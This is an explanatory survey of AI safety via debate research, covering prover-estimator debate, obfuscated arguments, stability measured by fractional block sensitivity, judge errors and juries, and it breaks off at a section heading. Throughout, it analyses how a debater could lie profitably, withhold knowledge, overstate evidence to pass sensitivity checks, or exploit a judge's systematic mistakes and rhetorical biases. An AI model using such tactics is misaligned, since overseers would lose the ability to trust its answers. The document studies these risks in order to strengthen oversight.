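Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the four main ingredients of their safety case. Whether prover-estimator debate provides one depends on what counts as a solution. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an argument is unstable, the developer gets no answer, but the debater isn't rewarded for lying.

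In the discussion of the post, Jacob Pfau asked Beth Barnes why this hadn't changed her view of the problem. He asked whether she already knew that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, or whether she thought Bob's strategy was too inefficient to matter. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. In her 2020 post, she had asked how to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated dishonest ones. She pointed out that a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated is already safe from them, so safety alone doesn't answer that question. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

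An honest debater can prove that the quick test for primes works, but the proof is a chain of lemmas that must all be correct, so a liar can respond that one of them is probably wrong. According to Barnes, this proof differs from the argument in the factoring example because mathematicians have concepts that let them see quickly whether a lemma holds, so they would know where to look for a mistake. Nobody has comparable concepts for finding the factors of a large number. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish the two cases. Prover-estimator debate doesn't test for this difference and judges both arguments by how much depends on each subclaim.

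Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that if Bob picked subclaims at random, he would need about qᵈ debates to catch a lie once. The main advantage of their protocol is that it reduces this number to about ρᵈ, but when a claim needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q and there is no reduction.

Suppose the example above had ten rounds of splitting instead of one, with a single false subclaim among the million or so at the bottom. A lying Alice would gain 4 points in all but about one debate in a million, compared with 1 point for an honest answer. In that one debate, she would lose about 4.2 million points. Her average would still be zero, as the theorem guarantees, but a training run of 100,000 debates would probably never include the loss. If the developer made the stakes grow more slowly, true claims that rest on long chains would stop earning points. The result improves on earlier recursive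 protocols, in which lying could be rewarded on average, but it doesn't solve the problem Barnes found with long chains of reasoning.

Barnes also thought the paper's title, which describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading and expected the team to change it. The 2026 version keeps the title, although the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

How much this matters depends on how many true claims have arguments that don't rely on long chains. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used poor tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a counterexample from Paul Christiano, in which a model learns to translate a language without seeing translated text. The model might interpret a sentence correctly without having any short argument for its interpretation that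 it could give a person.

### Bob has to know what Alice knows

The calculation for the lying Alice assumed that she didn't know which subclaim was false either. If she does know and Bob doesn't, she can pick one of the three true subclaims, say "too low" and gain 4 points every time, whereas honesty would have earned her 1. She doesn't need to be certain. By Bob's estimates, any subclaim she picks has a 75% chance of being true, and if she can raise that above 81.25%, she scores more on average by lying than by being honest.

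The theorem rules this out by allowing Bob to use Alice's strategy as part of his own. He can predict which subclaim she would choose in response to any set of probabilities and adjust his estimates accordingly. Irving spelled out this shared-knowledge condition, in short "B knows what A knows", in the forum discussion.

Even two copies of one model may not be fully matched. If Alice privately multiplies two large primes and builds her argument around the product, she knows the factors, but Bob can't find them even though he has the same abilities. In the theorem, each of Alice's moves is a fixed function of the question and the debate so far, so Bob can reproduce it. But a language model that reasons privately and chooses its words partly at random has information that its copy lacks. Irving proposes letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or her context, which would restore the balance only if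 Bob sees everything Alice is using.

Bob can be stronger than Alice without breaking the guarantee, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument does well against a Bob of any size. The guarantee fails when Bob is weaker than Alice, for example if a developer uses an older, better-understood model to check a new one. Developers may find that arrangement attractive because they have more reason to trust the older model.

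### How to measure obfuscation

To test how often obfuscation occurs, researchers need false claims whose flaws they can locate. They could use programs with known bugs or mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. One copy of a model would argue for the false claim by splitting it into subclaims. A second copy, with the same computing budget, would estimate the probability of the main claim and of each subclaim.

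If the second copy accepts the false claim, it has been misled or lacks the necessary knowledge, which is a different problem. If it rejects the claim and picks out the bad subclaim, debate is working. The researchers would count the cases in which it confidently rejects the claim but does no better than chance at locating the error. They would also have to check whether the first copy can locate it more reliably. If it can, it is withholding information, and the shared-knowledge condition has failed.

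They could then give the second copy ten and then a hundred times the computing power. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant guessed that mild obfuscation is common, because a debater often knows that more work would turn up a better answer. In most such cases, the opponent could win by using more computing power. Factoring is different because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is extremely wide. A flaw that turns up with ten times the computing power is a lesser problem than the one Barnes and Christiano described, in which the flaw stays hidden at every feasible budget.

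The rate would also depend on how hard the first copy tries to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose without prompting in the human debates, and they suspect that debaters in some settings will tend towards it. A model that is only following instructions to argue for a false answer might rarely obfuscate, so a low rate in such a model would be weak evidence that a model trained to win would also have a low rate.

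Flaws are easy to locate in proofs and programs, but many of their conclusions depend on every step being right. A rate measured on them might not apply to research questions, where several lines of evidence often support a conclusion. Pfau suggested a set of questions closer to research advice, in which the debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The answer is known, but a liar can describe a different correct proof, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue about which proof would be natural for a textbook, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

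## Do real arguments survive small errors in their steps?

Some research claims have enough evidence to survive a few mistakes, while others fail if a single step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning it tolerates small errors. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol with the same requirement and worked out the consequences of an unstable argument.

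### A majority of published papers

In their example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a social science paper and claims that a statistical assumption in it is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept her claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 such papers, so Alice's claim splits into 99 subclaims, one about each paper.

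Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the assumption. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and they then debate only that paper. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are wrong. So Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a wrong entry.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One wrong entry would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive. If his objection is correct, Alice loses immediately, even if all 50 entries are right.

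### Measuring sensitivity with a linear program

Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures this difference. It comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read to determine the output. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse her conclusion. When she counts 66 papers in favour, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block.

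Ordinary block sensitivity, as defined in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018), is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. Here it is 3, because three blocks use 51 of the 66 papers and leave too few for a fourth. The fractional version lets blocks overlap and gives each block B a weight w(B):

ρ = the maximum of Σ w(B), where w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

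According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), allowing only the weights 0 and 1 gives ordinary block sensitivity again. This calculation is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum subject to limits on other sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual puts a weight t(i) on each subclaim i:

ρ = the minimum of Σ t(i), where t(i) ≥ 0 and the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

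*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The packing program fits in as much block weight as possible, and its dual, the hitting program, finds the least total weight that still hits every block. If each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, every block of 17 has a total weight of exactly 1. The weights add up to 66/17, so ρ is about 3.9. Bob picks each subclaim with probability t(i)/ρ, so here he chooses uniformly among the 66.

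| Rule for reaching the conclusion | Alice's answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers | 50 in favour | 50 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 51 in favour | 25.5 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 55 in favour | 9.2 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 66 in favour | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 papers | All 99 in favour | 2.0 |
| All n steps must hold | All hold | n |
| All n steps must hold | At least one fails | 1 |

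A few papers beyond a bare majority make a large difference to stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability with a check that scientists use when combining studies, in which they leave out each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. Passing that check is a weaker requirement than having a low ρ. For example, a majority of 51 out of 99 papers survives the loss of any single paper, but its ρ is still 25.5.

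In a proof with n steps, every step is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is n. The last row shows that arguing that a proof is wrong is much easier, because Alice only has to name a failed step and Bob can put all the weight on it. The protocol is therefore far better suited to the claim that a program has a bug than to the claim that it has none.

The same number, ρ, limits how much errors can grow in prover-estimator debate. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion can be off by at most ρε. The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper used probabilities conditional on the answers to earlier subclaims, which caused the error in its main theorem. Barnes was responding to that version when she objected that stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. The corrected condition lets errors grow at each level. For example, it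 allows an argument with four necessary steps if the developer accepts a ρ of 4.

### The chance of catching a lie

The full protocol repeats Bob's random choice over d levels:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
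4. Bob picks a subclaim at random using the weights, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must then be false too, because true answers would have led to the true conclusion. Correcting all her false answers would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend it at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. The chance that Bob picks a false answer at all d levels, so that the judge rules against Alice, is at least

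(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses if the judge is always right about the last subclaim, so a developer can reject Alice's answer after a single loss. Running the debate 293 times would catch a lie with 99% probability. If every claim has 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 at the bottom of the tree, so this takes far fewer judgments than checking them all.

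However, each extra level greatly increases the number of debates needed. With ten levels and the same ρ, catching a lie with 99% probability takes about 4.8 million debates. If every majority vote were unanimous, ρ would be about 2, and ten levels would take about 4,700 debates.

Broad, shallow arguments therefore take less work to check than deep ones. Alice could reach a million subclaims by splitting each claim into 100 at each of three levels, or into 10 at each of six. At a ρ of 4, the chance of catching a lie is 1 in 64 with three levels and 1 in 4,096 with six. But the broad argument requires her to answer 100 subclaims at once. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said that stability trades off against compactness. She thinks what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals which debater is dishonest.

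### Could Bob choose his questions more cleverly?

Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other way of choosing questions is much better. In one possible world, all of Alice's answers are true, and in another, the answers in one sensitive block are different, so her conclusion is false. Someone who never asks about a subclaim in that block can't tell the two worlds apart.

Now choose the block at random, in proportion to the packing weights w(B). The blocks that contain any given subclaim have a total weight of at most 1, and all the blocks together have a weight of ρ, so the chosen block contains that subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, repeating the choice at each level reduces this to at most ρ⁻ᵈ for a subclaim at the bottom. Asking m questions therefore reveals a difference with probability at most mρ⁻ᵈ.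 To be right with probability 1 − δ in both worlds, Bob and the judge must ask at least

(1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions.

With ρ = 4, three levels and 99% accuracy, this comes to 63 questions. The protocol above uses 293, but the ratio between the two stays about the same as the argument gets deeper.

This limit applies to the total number of questions the judge asks people and predictions Bob makes of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's questions to one, but Bob then has to work through all qᵈ subclaims himself. The limit holds even if Bob and the judge see the whole argument in advance, choose each question based on earlier answers and talk freely with Alice.

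The proof also assumes that every question at the bottom is different and that human judgement is a black box, so the answers to some questions give no clue about the rest. A real debater might do better by using the kind of mathematical understanding that Barnes wanted a protocol to account for. Li and colleagues also ask whether it could help Bob that he can solve the same problems as Alice. They doubt that anyone could read human judgement like a computer program, but think a milder change to the black-box assumption might allow a better protocol.

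### What changes when honesty is a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof assumes that he knows what she knows. In the new protocol, he makes the same calculation against every opponent. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing by keeping that knowledge from him. A developer could use an older, weaker model as Bob, or even ordinary code that solves the linear program and draws random numbers. The number of sensitive blocks can be very large when there are many subclaims, but for a majority vote a simple formula gives the weights.

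Someone must still check that the subclaims determine whether the main claim is true. Li and colleagues assume people can do this easily, and they allow the agreed rule to exclude splits that would be hard to verify. Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in her argument.

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, but this is only approximately true for Bob. In a single debate, he would do better to pick a subclaim he recognises as false than to choose at random. Over enough repeated debates, choosing at random almost always catches a lie, so recognising the false subclaim helps him very little.

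The new guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it covers each question separately, while prover-estimator debate limits errors only on average. A model trained with prover-estimator debate could answer 95% of questions correctly and still make all its mistakes on the few that matter most. In the new protocol, every false answer has at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of losing a debate.

However, an honest debater wins only on questions that have a stable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's assumption, she has no other argument for it, and the limit on ρ is 4. She loses if she reports the true count. But if she exaggerates and says 66, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob has only a 16 in 66 chance of picking one of her false entries, so with a single level she wins 76% of the time. Over 17 debates, the number needed to catch 99% of false conclusions at this limit, she has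 less than a 1% chance of winning them all. But an honest Alice has no chance, so on close questions training would still reward her slightly for overstating the evidence. A developer could avoid this by letting her decline to answer, which the published protocol doesn't allow.

### Which arguments are stable enough?

A long proof, or a claim that a large program has no bugs, has a high ρ because every part has to be right. Li and colleagues defend excluding such arguments by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. This is reasonable, but the steps of a mathematical proof need not be uncertain, and when a computer can check every step, a developer doesn't need debate.

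The restriction matters more for arguments in which every step is necessary and only people can judge the steps. The physics arguments in Barnes's experiments may have been of this kind. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues is another example, which needs all four of its main claims and so has a ρ of 4 at the top level. Arguments that a system is safe often have this form, because one overlooked danger can make the conclusion false.

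Claims with many separate supports do better, even if they also rely on a few necessary assumptions. Suppose all 66 supporting papers used the same questionnaire. Alice could add a subclaim that the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to. This would raise ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would pick the new subclaim about one time in five.

When another commenter asked which claims lack stable arguments, Irving replied that the answer also depends on what Alice knows. Rewriting a problem as a polynomial over a finite field always creates plenty of independent evidence, which can be used to make an argument stable. Irving called this a "silly" way to satisfy the condition. The requirement that Alice know the answer to every subclaim is meant to exclude it.

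### Why the supports must be independent

A low ρ doesn't guarantee that the supports lead to the truth. If nine sources are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if eight of them copied the ninth, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

| Where the nine reports come from | Chance that the majority is right | ρ when all nine agree |
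|---|---|---|
| Nine independent sources | 98% | 1.8 |
| Three independent sources, each reported three times | 90% | 1.8 |
| One source, reported nine times | 80% | 1.8 |

Bob's calculation can't distinguish these cases, because ρ depends only on the rule and Alice's answers. The debate can also reach a false conclusion without anyone lying. Alice may describe all nine reports correctly, so that Bob finds no false entry, but the original source may have been mistaken. The fault is then in the agreed rule, which treats a majority of reports as proof of the claim.

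Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist by adapting a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They replace each human judgement with a majority vote over the answers to several other questions that bear on it. The proof requires each answer to be very reliable and the mistakes in the answers to be nearly independent.

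The reliability of each judgement matters because a long argument contains many of them. Suppose an argument needs 100 judgements to be right. If a majority of nine independent sources decides each judgement, and each source is right 80% of the time, the chance that all 100 judgements are right is only about 14%. With 21 sources per judgement, the chance rises to about 91%, but the argument then needs 2,100 independent sources.

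This construction also weakens the claim that prover-estimator debate needs stability only to be useful and not to be safe. If the evidence is correlated, the argument may reach a different answer once a developer has replaced the original judgements with majority votes, and the debate could then confirm a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that asking people more questions cannot establish independence. Someone has to know how the evidence arose, for example whether two studies used the same data. A writer from outside debate research tried to formalise the problem in a forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, but said that no specialist had checked the work.

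The debaters could also argue about independence, but a judge would then have to settle that argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, but leave the question open.

### Testing stability in real arguments

No one seems to have published a measurement of ρ, or of how independent the supports are, in debates between people or language models. Researchers who combine scientific studies may have measured something similar in their own field.

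In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. To reflect the stability condition, they had more capable models check each final subclaim several times and took the majority verdict. Repeated checks can make the final ruling more consistent, but they don't change how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so ρ stays the same. The checks also may not be independent, since a model that misreads a passage once may misread it again.

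Pfau's "proof advice" questions, about textbook proofs that the judge can't see, could be a more direct test. He meant them to stand in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

For example, a debate might be about whether a calculus textbook uses the intermediate value theorem to prove that every cubic equation has a real solution. The honest debater could point out that the theorem appears earlier in the chapter, that it makes the proof very short, and that the exercises use the same method. All three may follow from the textbook author's decision to organise the chapter around that theorem, so they may not be independent evidence.

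Researchers could collect such arguments for several hundred proofs by asking the honest debater to list its supports and state how the conclusion depends on them, which is enough to calculate ρ. They could then compare the supports with the textbooks to see how often each type is right and whether different types are wrong on the same questions. If nine supports were each right 80% of the time, a majority vote that was right 98% of the time would suggest that they were independent, while one that was right only slightly more than 80% of the time would suggest a common source.

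The researchers would have to stop debaters from quoting the proof, since one genuine quotation could settle the question. They would also need a way for the judge to check the supporting claims without seeing the book. Even then, the answer depends on one author's choice of proof, and the supporting claims may be more or less independent of each other than the evidence for a good experiment.

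## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest debater with a stable argument always wins if the judge is right about the final subclaim. Real judges sometimes get that subclaim wrong, and the consequences depend on the kind of mistake.

A random mistake, such as a slip of attention, is one the judge probably wouldn't repeat if asked the same question again. A systematic mistake is one the judge makes whenever it faces the same kind of question, for example because it holds a false belief or trusts confident speakers too much. Repeating a debate averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. A debater can also learn which mistakes a judge reliably makes and win by steering the debate towards them, which researchers call judge hacking.

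### A judge who is wrong 2% of the time

In the earlier example with a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three levels, 293 debates were enough to catch a lie, because a developer with a perfect judge can reject Alice's answer after a single loss.

The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of the final questions, at random. An honest Alice would then lose 2% of her debates. Her chance of winning all 293 would be 0.98²⁹³, or about 0.3%, so the developer would reject almost every true answer.

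Comparing loss rates works better. In one debate out of 64, Bob leads a lying Alice to a false subclaim, and the judge recognises it 98% of the time. In the other 63, she ends up defending something true, and the judge wrongly rules against her 2% of the time. Her loss rate is

(1/64 × 0.98) + (63/64 × 0.02) = 3.5%.

The developer has to distinguish 3.5% from 2.0%. Doing so with 99% reliability in both directions takes about 2,500 debates, more than eight times as many as with a perfect judge.

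Judge errors increase the number of debates needed much more when the argument is deeper. Each extra level divides the gap between the two loss rates by ρ, and halving the gap quadruples the number of debates. With ten levels, a 2% random error rate raises the number from about 4.8 million to about 500 billion.

### A more accurate judge who never catches the lie

Systematic mistakes can do more harm at a lower rate. In the earlier example about published papers, a lying Alice needed at least 17 false entries among her 66. If she argues this way at three levels, supporting each false entry with 17 more, 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 answers at the bottom of the tree are false, or about 0.5%.

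If the judge is always wrong about those 4,913 questions and right about the rest, Alice wins every debate. This judge is more accurate than the one who made random mistakes (99.5% versus 98%), but no amount of repetition exposes the lie.

Such a match would be very unlikely if Alice chose her false claims without regard to the judge's mistakes, but she chooses how to split each claim, and training rewards her for finding subjects on which the judge is consistently wrong. Comparing loss rates therefore fixes the protocol only if the judge's mistakes are random.

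### What the theorem about varying answers covers

One version of doubly-efficient debate allows an oracle whose answers vary randomly and independently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can still check a long computation that uses these answers, as long as the computation gives the right result more than two thirds of the time.

The theorem needs a condition because small inaccuracies can add up. If each probability that Alice states is slightly off in a computation with T steps, the combined error could change the conclusion. The condition limits this effect. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

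|P(M outputs 1 using O) − P(M outputs 1 using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the chance of "yes" on any question).

Three simple computations show how K can vary:

| How the computation reaches "yes" | Chance of "yes" on each question | K |
|---|---|---|
| It picks one of 100 questions at random and returns the answer | Any | About 1 |
| Most of 101 answers are "yes" | 90% | About 2 |
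| All 100 answers are "yes" | 99.9% | At least 95 |

In the last row, the conclusion is "yes" about 90.5% of the time. Raising each chance by a tenth of a percentage point makes "yes" certain, so the output changes 95 times as much as the answers did. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K², so the 20 million needed when K is 1 become about 180 billion when K is 95. In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, but the theorem saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

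The debaters must also simulate the oracle's random answers in a way that neither can rig. At each step, Alice states a probability. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides the answer. The result is truly random if either number is. If Bob never disputes any of Alice's probabilities, the last simulated answer decides the debate. An honest debater wins at least three times in five, so taking the majority of about 130 debates gives the right verdict 99% of the time.

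The theorem covers disagreement among people but not errors they share. If 90% of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the correct figure for Alice to state is 90%. The debate then reproduces the mistake, and its conclusion is right only if the rest of the computation can compensate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the theorem only partly addresses human fallibility. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions, which could be any questions, or on a set picked at random.

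### Verdicts that depend on a few readings

Debate saves time by having the judge check very little, which makes each check more important. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript, to reach the right verdict every time. They prove that this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length for every question that a polynomial-length debate can decide. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is around 20.

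The judge needs to read nearly this many bits. If he reads 20, choosing each based on the ones before it, he can reach only about a million different positions in the input and transcript, depending on what he finds. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input and he reads fewer than 20, some of those bits can never affect his verdict. Even a judge who chooses which bits to read at random and accepts an error rate of one third needs to read about 17.

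The model assumes the judge reads every bit correctly. In the circuit debate described earlier, 20 of the 23 bits he reads give the location of the disputed gate and three give its claimed values. If he has a random 2% chance of misreading each bit, he reads all 23 correctly only 63% of the time.

If the judge misreads the location, he usually checks a sound gate and misses the lie. If he misreads a value, he may think a sound gate is faulty. For gates whose output flips whenever one input does, a lying Alice escapes detection about 35% of the time, and an honest Alice loses about 6% of the time. If software reads the location, both risks are about 6%.

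By contrast, suppose a judge reads a million votes, 60% of them in favour, and misreads 2% at random. He still counts about 59.6% in favour and reaches the right conclusion. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to read all those votes, but he also loses the protection they gave against misreadings. When the last reading is a person's answer to a hard question, the verdict is about as reliable as that answer.

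### A judge who runs out of time

A judge who reasons correctly can also be wrong because he hasn't heard enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the correct answer depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features, up to N each. They don't lie about features, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them on the features he sees, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to his final belief.

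If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With just one more relevant feature, the judge can end up completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which debate does badly:

- **Unfair questions** require more evidence on one side. Suppose a program passed all four of its tests, each debater can reveal three features, and programs pass each test only 10% of the time. Alice reveals three passes and Bob reveals irrelevant facts. The judge ends up 90% sure that the program failed the fourth test, so Bob wins with a false answer.
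- **Unstable questions** can change their answer with every new fact. Suppose the debaters argue about whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50% until he has seen all of them. If switches are very rarely on, he is nearly certain after each turn, but he changes his mind whenever a debater reveals another one that is on.
- **Distracting questions** let a debater stall. Bob reveals an unlikely problem, and Alice has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. In a harsher version, each problem costs her several turns.

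The result for the four tests depends on the judge ignoring that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge could treat Bob's failure to show a failed test as evidence that there wasn't one, since he needed only one to win. Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of inference when they argue that one line of debate can stand for the whole tree. The inference doesn't help with the switches, because revealing one more switch wouldn't settle the question for either side.

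Recursive debate does help there, because the debaters can keep halving the disputed group of switches until one is left. Feature debates don't allow claims about groups of features. Kovařík and Carey think allowing such high-level claims is critical to making debate work.

They also analyse a more favourable case, in which each feature is independent evidence. The order of the arguments then doesn't matter, and each debater should present the strongest evidence available. The judge's error depends on the evidence the debaters leave out. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Three arguments in its favour each multiply the odds by four, and twenty arguments against it each halve them. A judge who hears three arguments per side ends at 8 to 1 in favour, but with all the evidence the odds would be about 16,000 to 1 against.

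The judge can limit this error if the debaters present their strongest evidence first, because then no remaining argument is stronger than the last one he heard from the same side. If he knows that only two arguments against the claim remain, the odds can't fall below 2 to 1 in favour, so he can safely stop.

Repeating a feature debate doesn't correct these errors, since the debaters have the same reasons to reveal the same features each time. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with wrong beliefs about which worlds are likely. They warn that failures that occur only in worst-case worlds when the judge is accurate might become the norm when the judge is biased.

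### Can rhetoric change a human verdict?

Evidence that people make systematic mistakes in debates comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates from four detective stories. One language model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device:

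- presenting information early to anchor the judge's opinion
- logical fallacies
- unnecessary jargon
- extra length.

The researchers gave each rhetorical device to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

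The devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a device from one side to the other therefore changed each side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. Individually, the four devices had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their potential to mislead. They tried each manipulated debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result therefore doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It is more relevant to a debater trained to win, which would also keep whatever sways the judge.

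A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. Debate is supposed to protect judges through such replies. The experiment shows that hearing two sides doesn't remove the effect of rhetoric, but it didn't test how much a prepared opponent could reduce that effect.

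According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. Carro and colleagues also cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to hack a weak model judge.

### Can debate correct a judge's false beliefs?

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three turns each, using up to 100 words per turn. The experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

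The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after a debate. The researchers did not tell the models in this comparison what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
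| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. People who judged debates reached 57.6%, but they started below 50%, so guessing again at random would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%. Their final accuracy was higher than that but still far from reliable.

Confidence was a useful but limited sign of accuracy. Among people who rated their confidence after the debate at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A developer who kept only those verdicts would discard almost three quarters of the total.

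In other tests, the researchers told models to hold either a true or a false belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it had a true belief, but its accuracy with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to believe something may only be following instructions, so these figures might not show how debate affects mistakes a model makes on its own.

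### When does a jury help?

One response to judge errors is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Irving suggested this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking.

A jury that decides by majority vote can magnify a mistake its members share. If each of 101 judges is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a rhetorical trick lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority is right only about 23% of the time, much less often than a single judge. A jury therefore protects against a trick only if enough of its members resist it.

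*SLMJury* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors limit juries of small language models. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time on whether answers were correct, while the best of ten three-model juries reached 89.61%. Three judges of the same accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 97%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. The study gives a formula for the variance of a jury's error,

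(1/k) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (k − 1)r],

where k is the number of judges, e is each judge's error rate and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/k. When r is 1, adding judges changes nothing.

With human judges, Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it under majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence. These were the highest final accuracies in the study. Most of the increase came from the debates. Individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added only about one point and weighted voting about four. Talking the question over after the debate didn't help either, as people's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

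None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of model juries. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right. Without the agreement requirement, minority judges whose instructions matched the truth gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with false instructions switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

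The exception was a group of seven judges drawn from different models. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. This supports the argument for diversity, although the researchers had told the judges what to believe. None of these experiments trained debaters to exploit a jury, so they don't show whether a diverse jury would resist judge hacking.

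### What wrong verdicts do to debaters who are learning

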